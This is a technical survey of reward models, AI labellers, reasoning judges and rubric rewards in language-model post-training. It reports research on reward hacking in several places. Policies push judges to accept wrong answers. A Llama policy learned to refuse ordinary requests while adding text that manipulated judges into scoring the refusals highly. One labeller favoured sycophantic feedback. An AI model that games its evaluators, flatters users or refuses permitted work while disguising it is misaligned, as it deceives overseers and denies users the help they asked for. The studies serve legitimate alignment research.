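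$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\phi_k$ is the score on behaviour $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. The fit uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings by making the probability of picking an answer from those remaining proportional to $e^{r}$. Each weight belongs to a named behaviour, so a developer can read off what the labels encourage.

For sycophancy, each model ranked five pieces of feedback on the same poem or mathematical solution, once for a user who liked the work and once for a user who disliked it. A labeller that simply ranked high ratings first would agree with the user in one case and disagree in the other. To score sycophancy, a grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a fresh answer, and judged how far the original feedback had moved from that answer towards what the user wanted to hear, so praise that the work deserved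 did not count.

An AI labeller may not apply a principle even when its constitution states it. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so among answers with the same scores on every other item, its rankings favoured the more sycophantic one. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

The reason the three models differ is less clear. Each wrote, graded and ranked its own feedback, so any of these steps could account for the difference. Gemma may also have been responding to some other quality that accompanied sycophancy but was missing from the rubric. In either case, the positive weight is an incentive that a policy could exploit. Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could replace it with a penalty, which made trained models less sensitive to the user's opinion.

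### How biased labels reach the policy

Gaebler and colleagues also put a known bias into labels and followed it through training. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a described person, and the researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. Women make up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Between 52% and 58% of the models' original preferences already matched the gender stereotype. The researchers reversed each remaining preference with probability $q$, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1, so that at $q=1$ every label favoured the stereotype.

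They fine-tuned five conventional reward models on 400 of these pairs, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each reward model then chose the best answers from a fixed pool, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate those answers. As $q$ rose, the policies' job recommendations became substantially more stereotyped. Their film recommendations did too, although neither the altered labels nor the chosen answers involved films.

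Policies trained with the rubric reward changed little. One rubric item measures whether a model treats people differently because of their demographic group, but not which group benefits, so no single weight can directly reward the stereotype. A combination of other items might still do so indirectly. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because its weights came from 200 altered pairs and unaltered rankings from three other tasks, while the conventional models were fine-tuned on altered pairs alone. The policies also only imitated answers from a fixed pool, so it is unclear whether they would change as little under reinforcement learning with the rubric reward.

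### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

A reward model can learn a bias even from labels that are all correct. Suppose a dataset contains four pairs, and the annotator always chooses the answer with more useful points.

| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 useful points, 150 words | 2 useful points, 100 words |
| 2 | 4 useful points, 200 words | 2 useful points, 100 words |
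| 3 | 5 useful points, 250 words | 4 useful points, 200 words |
| 4 | 6 useful points, 300 words | 3 useful points, 150 words |

One reward model gives an answer one point of score for each useful point. Another gives it one point for every 50 words. They assign the same score to all eight answers, so they predict the same choices and receive the same average penalty, 0.20. A third model that averages the two scores does equally well. (Larger multiples of these scores would fit four unanimous labels better still, but this applies to all three models alike.)

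The three models give different predictions only when useful points don't all take 50 words. For example, if the better answer makes 4 useful points in 120 words and the other makes 3 in 250, the first model gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, the length model 7%, and the mixed model 31%. One label on this pair would separate the models, while a million more comparisons in which every useful point takes 50 words would leave them tied. If the annotator chooses the better answer, the penalty is 0.31 for the first model and 2.67 for the length model.

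Real datasets contain some pairs that separate length from quality, because the two are never perfectly correlated. But if these pairs are rare, the reward model has little evidence for telling length and quality apart, and annotators who are swayed by length will label some of the pairs in favour of the longer answer. Collecting more data from the same annotators and models then reinforces the mistake.

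Lamparth and colleagues stress that comparisons cannot fully determine the reward, however many are collected. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't affect the policy, because the constant cancels when the tilt formula rescales the probabilities. But a reward that tracks length instead of quality changes which answers the policy learns to write.

When several rewards fit the labels equally well, the one that training produces depends on how the model represents text beforehand. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of useful points and length in units of 50 words, with both weights starting at zero. The two features have identical values in the toy dataset, so gradient descent gives them equal weights and produces the mixed model. Now suppose the pretrained model represents length at twice the scale, as if in units of 25 words. Length then gets twice the weight and has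 values twice as large, so it accounts for 80% of every score difference, even though the labels are the same.

### What the pretrained model contributes

Reward models show traces of the language models they came from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They have each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom".

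They measured such differences systematically with a word list from psychology that separates agency (success, skill and other individual goals) from communion (love, friendship and other relationships). They scored 263 words on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did when the question asked for the greatest thing. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

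The contrast between Llama-based and Gemma-based models is relative, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the list. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it existed before any reward-model training.

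Christian and colleagues also used the tilt formula in reverse to compute a reward from the difference between two language models. If training turned Gemma into Llama, the reward for a token would be the logarithm of its probability under Llama divided by its probability under Gemma, apart from a constant. Raw log-ratios give too much weight to tokens that both models would almost never write. A rise in probability from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ gives a log-ratio of 6.9. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally widened with model size.

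To test whether enough preference data would remove the difference between the two families, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both with identical settings, using two preference datasets, one with about 77,000 comparisons. The difference appeared again, and they describe it as surprisingly durable when they varied the source and quantity of the data. Since both families had the same labels, the labels can't explain why their scores differ. The evidence is less direct for essays and advice, because one-word replies are a narrow test and the researchers infer the effect on a trained policy from the highest-scoring words.

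### A language model's own probabilities as a reward

The design of the scorer also affects what it learns from a given set of labels. A scalar reward model multiplies the pretrained model's internal representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers $h(x,y)$, by a learned list of weights $u$. A language model can also provide a score without this extra layer, through its own probabilities, as in DPO:

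$$r_{\text{head}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)\qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second is called an implicit reward. Developers can train both from the same language model, with the same labels and Bradley–Terry penalty, but several groups had found that implicit rewards ranked unfamiliar answers less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated why in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

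Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn an implicit reward that recognises correct answers without learning to produce them. This contradicts an existing explanation, which held that implicit rewards are harder to learn because raising an answer's reward also raises its probability. The model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in their main experiments, and a margin of $\delta=0.01$, the factor is 2.7. A model that produces a correct answer once in a million attempts could therefore score every correct answer above every incorrect one while still producing a correct answer less than three times in a million.

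They checked this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, because these are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, the implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scoring head. When the same model wrote a route for each network, none was valid.

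Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. For the mathematics, they hold the internal representations fixed and train only the last layer. One training step on a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ then changes the scoring head's score for another answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big)$$

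If a paraphrase of the chosen answer has a similar representation, its score rises too, even if it shares no words with the original.

For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the answers have in common. Next-token probabilities must add up to one, so raising one lowers others. Suppose that after some prompt "yes" has probability 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and a third token 0.1. In the formula of Razin and colleagues, a step that rewards "yes" as the chosen answer acts on "yes" with a coefficient of 0.42 and on "certainly" with a coefficient of −0.48. The step therefore pushes down the reward for "certainly", even though it means the same as "yes". For one-token answers, they prove that an implicit reward trained in this way stays at chance when ranking tokens absent from its training data. A scoring head can rank these tokens correctly if the representations separate good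 answers from bad ones.

The effect was especially clear in a small experiment in which the researchers trained every layer. They wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and labelled the agreeing replies as better. Both rewards were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the scoring head was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, which means it ranked nearly every pair backwards. This is an extreme case because there were so few different replies to learn from.

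Razin and colleagues then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data, either 2,000 pairs of chat answers or 1,000 pairs of mathematics answers. The figures are average accuracies, and guessing would give 50%.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
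| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scoring head was much better when the wording or source changed within a subject, as the theory predicts, but it was not better in general. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten percentage points more accurate than the scoring head on mathematics and code, which the theory does not explain. The researchers also ruled out two other possible causes of the gap: the implicit reward's use of representations from the middle of an answer, and its division by the reference model's probabilities.

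Wording also affects the scoring head, whose accuracy on chat fell by nearly nine points when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the answers. Pan and colleagues suggest that rewording an answer can shift its score partly because a small change gives the reward model a sequence of tokens it has probably never seen.

### From mathematics to essays and advice

A reward model may be unreliable outside the subject it was trained on. In the last row of the table, a scoring head that ranked 97.1% of mathematics pairs correctly did no better than chance on chat and code.

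Correctness labels teach a reward model to separate right solutions from wrong ones by whatever features distinguish them in the training data. Some of these features, such as arithmetic errors, rarely matter in an essay, and others may be misleading there. For example, if correct solutions use numbered steps more often than wrong ones, the reward model may learn to score numbered steps higher, which would be a poor way to judge a letter of condolence.

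The labels also leave out most of what makes advice good. Two replies to the diabetes question may both be correct, but one explains the most urgent step first and the other puts it after ten less important ones. A label that records only correctness doesn't distinguish between them, or show whether the tone suits a worried reader. As in the toy dataset, the score for such features depends on the reward model's pretraining and on which features happened to occur with correct answers.

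This result comes from small training sets, and the 50.5% is an average over several chat and code datasets, so accuracy may have been above chance on some and below it on others. A reward model with more varied training data may transfer better. Training on chat did give the scoring head some ability to rank mathematics and code, with 62.1% accuracy. But a high score on mathematics is no evidence that a reward model can judge essays, so developers need to test it on the kind of answer it will score.

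### What label collectors can do

The toy dataset suggests collecting balanced pairs, in which the longer answer is better about half the time. To build them, a developer can ask for a concise good answer and a long poor one, or sample several answers of similar length from the same model. The gender experiment supports this indirectly, since policies became steadily more stereotyped as the labels moved from near balance to complete agreement with the stereotype. However, Gaebler and colleagues changed which answer won, not which answers the labellers compared, and they knew in advance which feature to vary. Balancing length also does not balance confidence or flattery, which the collector would have to balance separately.

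A second method keeps the content fixed and varies the style. The collector rewrites an answer with the same facts but in a more confident tone or in twice as many words. If the style does not matter, the two versions should tie, and the Bradley–Terry penalty for a tie is lowest when their scores are equal. The evidence for this method comes mostly from measurement. The paraphrase tests of Razin and colleagues revealed a dependence on wording that was not visible from accuracy on the original answers. In the sycophancy study, removing only the user's opinion from the prompt let the grader separate flattery from deserved praise. Neither experiment added such pairs to the training data, so they support the method more for finding bias than for removing it. Rewriting can also change the meaning by accident, for instance when a confident version drops a necessary warning.

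Collectors can also use several groups of annotators. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a reward's measured dependence on a feature varies with who provides the labels, including whether they are people or language models. For example, among the three AI labellers with the same constitution, the weight on sycophancy was positive for one and negative for another. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the reward fitted to GPT-OSS's labels had rank correlations of only 0.35–0.45 with existing open reward models. On these prompts, the rewards fitted to Gemma's and Qwen's labels agreed with the existing models about as well as those models agreed with one another. Gaebler and colleagues caution that closer agreement is not necessarily better, because the existing models may reward sycophancy themselves.

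Preferences can be compared across groups of labellers only if the collector records who gave each label. If one group chooses the agreeing answer 65% of the time and an equally large group does so 45% of the time, the pooled figure of 55% describes neither group. Separate records show where the groups' tastes differ, but they do not reveal a taste that every group shares. If all the groups favour long answers, the collector still needs pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

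## Choosing between a scoring model, a reasoning judge and pairwise comparison

A developer with preference labels can use them to train a scalar reward model, a judge that reasons before it scores an answer, or a judge that picks the better of two answers. The choice affects the cost of a training run, how much the developer can inspect, and how the reward fails once a policy trains against it. Yixin Liu and colleagues compared several of these designs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a gold judge as Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model.

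### What each scorer does and what it costs

A scalar reward model is usually the cheapest option for its size, because it generates no text, but the developer sees only a number.

A judge that does not reason outputs its score immediately as text, for example a digit from 0 to 9. Several answers to one prompt can get the same digit, so Liu and colleagues averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the reward is 6.7. Such a judge takes about as much compute as a scalar model of the same size, and its scores come with as little explanation.

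A reasoning judge writes an analysis before the score. The developer can read it and notice, for instance, that the judge missed a factual error, although a fluent analysis can make a bad answer look good. At its most thorough setting, an 8-billion-parameter judge in the study wrote an average of 982 tokens per answer, while the policy's answers were limited to 2,048. Scoring an answer can therefore take as much computing as writing it. Liu and colleagues trained each policy on 32 GPUs and ran the reasoning judge on another 32, and 1,200 training steps took about five days.

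A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. An answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats:

$$r(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i\ \text{beats}\ y_j\,]$$

Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. On the same hardware, pairwise training took about six times as long as scoring answers one at a time, so a five-day run would take a month. The average pairwise reward in a group is one half however good the answers are, so it doesn't show whether the policy is improving. To track progress, Liu and colleagues compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

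### Training against judges with and without reasoning

The gold judge, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 and supplied about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built on Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that fell with the squared difference between their score and the gold judge's. This second stage mainly cut the share of badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

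Liu and colleagues used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The gold judge then scored the trained policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking the reward. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally let gold scores peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. KL penalties of four different strengths, tried with that judge, did not prevent it either.

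With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. With the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores still fell, though less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### Why the gold scores kept rising

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led judges to accept the refusal as correct. The steep late rise in its gold score therefore probably marks when the policy learned this exploit.

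The same answers also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, about level with DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), without writing what the prompts asked for. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics. The other two policies did not reach the same level. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against answers written to manipulate the score, and several revisions aimed at this exploit also failed.

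The non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, did not share, so the gold scores fell and revealed the hacking. The reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b closely enough that the deceptive outputs they scored highly also received high gold scores. A developer who chose the final model by gold score would have picked one of the checkpoints that produced these outputs.

The experiment shows that reasoning judges moved policies closer to the gold judge's preferences, but not that the policies became more useful. The slow early rise may include real improvement, but only human readers could confirm that. Both judges that failed to detect the exploit date from 2025. A newer judge might detect it, but a policy trained against that judge could find another exploit.

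### What the reasoning judges depended on

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. The table shows agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
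| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning not learned from the gold judge | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The last judge learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the gold judge almost as often as its counterpart trained to imitate that reasoning (85.1 against 85.9), but the policies trained with it also learned to hack the reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. Imitation may help partly because the judge also inherits the gold judge's blind spots, so responses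 that exploit them score highly with both. The experiment can't separate this effect from better judgement.

Shorter reasoning by the judge also made reward hacking worse. Policies reached high training rewards sooner with the short setting, which averaged 43 tokens, than with the medium setting, which averaged 200.

Rubrics did not make up for a lack of reasoning. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used it both in its own training and when scoring the policy during training. This judge then agreed with the gold judge more than the best reasoning judge did, but the policies still exploited it. Reasoning without training on gold labels wasn't enough either. An unmodified Qwen3-4B model, used as a reasoning judge, soon gave its policies higher scores, but the gold judge's scores for them rose very little.

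Pairwise judging led to the same two outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges, which matched the gold judge's choice in 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The Llama policy trained with the non-reasoning judge severely hacked the reward. The one trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts. As before, it did so by manipulating the judge, so comparing answers did not protect against deception in this experiment.

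### Judge size and reference answers

Tasks with known answers allow a cleaner test, because accuracy can replace the gold judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from untuned judges that were given the solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly found the numbers 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

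Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were harder to fool. Wang measured how much more often a judge accepted wrong answers late in a run, as a share of the largest increase possible. For the smaller policy, the figure was 98% with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 82% with the 3-billion one and 37% with the 7-billion one. But judges of similar size from different families were not equally reliable. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the figure was 37% for Qwen2.5, 67% for Llama 3.1 and 85% for OLMo 2. Developers therefore have reason to test several judges instead of choosing by size.

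Training the larger policy on the correct answers raised its accuracy by five percentage points, so the judges were responsible for that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with correct answers. These runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that a larger judge only delays hacking over the course of 1,200 steps.

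*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a judge that sees only a candidate answer rates how plausible it is, not whether it is correct. When Qwen3 policies trained on their own verdicts about GSM8K solutions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%.

A reference answer gives the judge something to check against. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that references written by frontier models substantially improve the accuracy of weaker judges, and that human-written references can help stronger ones. In the medical experiment of Gunjal and colleagues, a judge with a reference also trained a better policy. The judge has more to read but makes no extra calls, so the main extra work is obtaining the references.

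### What a ranking keeps and loses

Judges are often better at comparing answers than at scoring them. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model and a text-generating one from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same labels. The text-generating model was much better at ranking pairs, but it lost most of this advantage when its probability of preferring an answer was used as the reward. After writing out its reasoning, such a model often gives its verdict a probability near 0 or 1, so slightly better and much better answers get similar rewards.

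They therefore rewarded each answer for the number of others it beat. This raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard-V2. Language models judge both benchmarks, and the deceptive Llama policy shows how misleading such scores can be. The policy's score also rose from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a gain that is harder to attribute to a judge's preferences because the benchmark has an answer key.

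Verdicts can also contradict one another, with answer A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The RRC method repeats each comparison several times, which takes more computation, and uses the majority verdict. If a cycle remains, it gives priority to the verdicts with the widest margins and overrides those that conflict with them.

A ranking discards how much better one answer is than another. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2. If a scorer reports these numbers exactly, GRPO gives the answers advantages of 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and −1.73. If GRPO uses their ranks instead, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training pushes down the third answer although it is nearly as good as the first. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, uses such evenly spaced rewards on the grounds that individual scores are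 noisy when many answers are similarly good. This makes sense if the judge can reliably detect small differences, but otherwise the ranking gives random differences the same weight as large ones.

A shared preference remains when scores are replaced with ranks. If four answers are equally good and the judge always prefers the one that opens with a compliment, that answer wins all three of its comparisons. If the other three answers win one each, its advantage is the same as in the earlier scoring example.

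### Scoring against fixed reference answers

*Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) also uses comparisons, but with the same reference answers throughout training. Before training, the developer collects a small set of these answers, of varying quality, and ranks them. The judge then compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins.

Comparing answers with fixed references can preserve large differences in quality without exaggerating small ones. If the references in the example above have qualities of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the first three answers beat all of them and score 1, while the last beats only one and scores 0.25. Training then favours all three good answers equally. Unlike win rates within a group, the average reward also shows whether the policy is improving, because the references don't change.

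Comparing against several references also makes the reward less noisy. If the judge errs at random in 20% of comparisons, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.4 with one reference and about 0.13 with ten, provided the errors are independent.

Comparing each answer with ten fixed references takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of answers only when the group has more than 21 answers. For a group of eight, the references require 80 comparisons and the pairs require 28. For a group of 64, the figures are 640 and 2,016.

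The method beat existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. The human comparison matters because it could reveal a policy that had only learned to get high scores from the judge.

The references still have to match the policy's ability. Once its answers beat all of them, every answer scores 1 and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the developer has to add stronger references. The method also assumes the judge's mistakes are mostly random. A preference for confident answers would bias all ten comparisons in the same direction, and text that manipulates the judge could win all ten.

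### A critic with an outside checker

*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final verdict to an outside checker instead of the judge. It trains two language models together. In the biography task, one model writes a biography, and the other, the critic, picks out a claim in it that is probably false. The checker first confirms that the claim appears in the text, so that the critic can't invent errors, and then tests it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

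The idea is that an answer is fully correct only if it passes its hardest test. With $R(x,y,c)$ equal to 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ passes check $c$ and 0 otherwise, the writer $\pi$ and the critic $\pi_c$ play the game

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y,c)\right]$$

A perfect critic would always find a failed check if one existed, so the checker would not have to test every claim. In practice the critic proposed four checks for each biography. Eight-sentence biographies contain about 30 separate claims. Wu and colleagues compared their method with checking every claim and with a scalar reward model. The results for a policy with 8 billion parameters were:

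| Reward | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Scalar reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic and checker | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic method needed less than a fifth of the checks, although this count excludes the computation needed to train and run the critic. The methods ranked in the same order in three repeated runs with a smaller policy and on medical topics, where 95.5% of claims were true with the critic and 94.5% with full checking.

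In programming, the critic proposes an input that might make the code fail. The method raised an instruction-tuned model's average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a full set of tests. It used 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million, which is a much clearer benefit than the gain in quality.

The method needed both the checker and a critic that keeps learning. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims in a smaller policy's biographies fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7%. With a fixed critic, the share rose to 82.5%, slightly above the full method's 81.7%, but the policy achieved this by making fewer claims. It made 17.8 true claims per biography, compared with 21.6 under the full method and 19.6 before training. On programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed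 real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted.

The method assumes that a reliable checker exists and covers what matters. Wikipedia can show where someone was born, but not whether a biography is well organised or leaves out the most important event. The experiment also uses the same fact-checking procedure in training and in the final evaluation. This favours the critic method over the scalar reward model, but does not affect the comparison with checking every claim, which also uses that procedure. It would also hide any errors the checker consistently makes.

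### Matching the scorer to the task and budget

An outside checker is the best choice for answers made up mainly of checkable claims, because persuasive wording doesn't change an encyclopedia entry or a test result. In the diabetes reply, a checker with a good medical source could test the statements about treatment, while a judge scored their order and tone. If there are few claims and each is easy to check, checking them all is simpler than training a critic. A judge with a reference answer suits tasks where the content of a good reply is known but the wording varies.

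For stories, jokes and other matters of taste, fixed references with a reasoning judge look most promising. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested scorers on pairs of creative texts that could not be ranked by grammar, factual accuracy or length. Scalar classifiers failed systematically, reward models that reasoned were 30% more accurate, and judges without special training were unreliable. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used both kinds of reward in training and found that a judge's yes-or-no verdict generally led to better writing than a reward model's continuous score. Neither result shows how well a reasoning judge holds up over a long training run.

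On a small budget, a scalar model or a non-reasoning judge is usable for best-of-N or a short training run. The developer should choose the scorer by testing it, stop training early and have people read the answers. A long run with such a scorer is a poor use of that budget. Liu and colleagues saw reward hacking with four sizes of judge and three policies, and the earlier results of Gao and colleagues and the mathematics experiments agree.

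The case for reasoning judges is weaker because it depends on scores from a gold judge that at least one policy had learned to deceive. The evidence for fixed references and for the adversarial critic comes from one paper each, though human readers' judgments support fixed references. None of these studies compares all the options using equal amounts of compute. Pairwise judging took six times as long in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the same compute could run a much larger judge that scores answers one at a time. It is not yet known which would produce the better policy.

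## Writing rubrics and grading answers against them

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. A more accurate judge corrects only the first problem.

### The rubric reward

For the question about the father's diabetes, a developer might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
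| Recommends seeing a doctor about treatment | 5 |
| Explains what type 2 diabetes is | 3 |
| Adds a disclaimer that the reply does not replace medical advice | 2 |
| Promises a cure | −4 |

The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if criterion $k$ holds for the reply and to 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts with the weights $w_k$ as follows:

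$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

A reply earns the points for a positively weighted criterion by meeting it, and the points for a negatively weighted criterion by avoiding the error it describes. A reply that recommends a doctor and explains the disease, but promises a cure, scores (5 + 3)/14, or 0.57. Adding the disclaimer raises the score to 10/14, or 0.71, although the false promise is still there. If the reply also claims that people with type 2 diabetes never need insulin, which is false and could do harm, the score stays at 10/14 because no criterion covers that claim.

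The sum also lets easy criteria make up for a serious failure. An honest reply that recommends a doctor but omits the explanation and the disclaimer scores (5 + 4)/14, or 0.64, which is lower than the score for the reply that promises a cure.

HealthBench instead subtracts the penalty and divides by the positive weights alone, so the cure-promising reply scores 4/10 without the disclaimer and 6/10 with it. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant shift and a change of scale, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. This no longer holds if the developer raises negative scores to zero. The penalty would then have no effect on a reply that promises a cure and meets no other criterion, which would score 0, the same as an empty reply.

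### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested two ways of turning a rubric into a score. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds the weights of the criteria the response meets. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls were worded positively, for example as "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earned the weight by avoiding the error. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

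They trained policies on about 20,000 medical and about 20,000 science prompts. Implicit aggregation did best, with relative gains over a judge's bare 1–10 rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. (A summary by Gunjal and colleagues on Scale AI's website gives up to 28% for a HealthBench subset.) The improvement over a judge with a reference answer was small but consistent. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse than a rubric written for each prompt.

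In the held-out HealthBench test described at the start, a reference answer alone raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%, and a rubric derived from the reference raised it to 35.9%. A model-written rubric without a reference gave 32.0%, and rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. These results suggest that the list format and the information in the reference each helped by about the same amount. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric variant significantly better than the reference-based judge, but the difference is 0.3 points.

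GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the trained policies, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from answers it overrates. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key.

### How often graders are wrong

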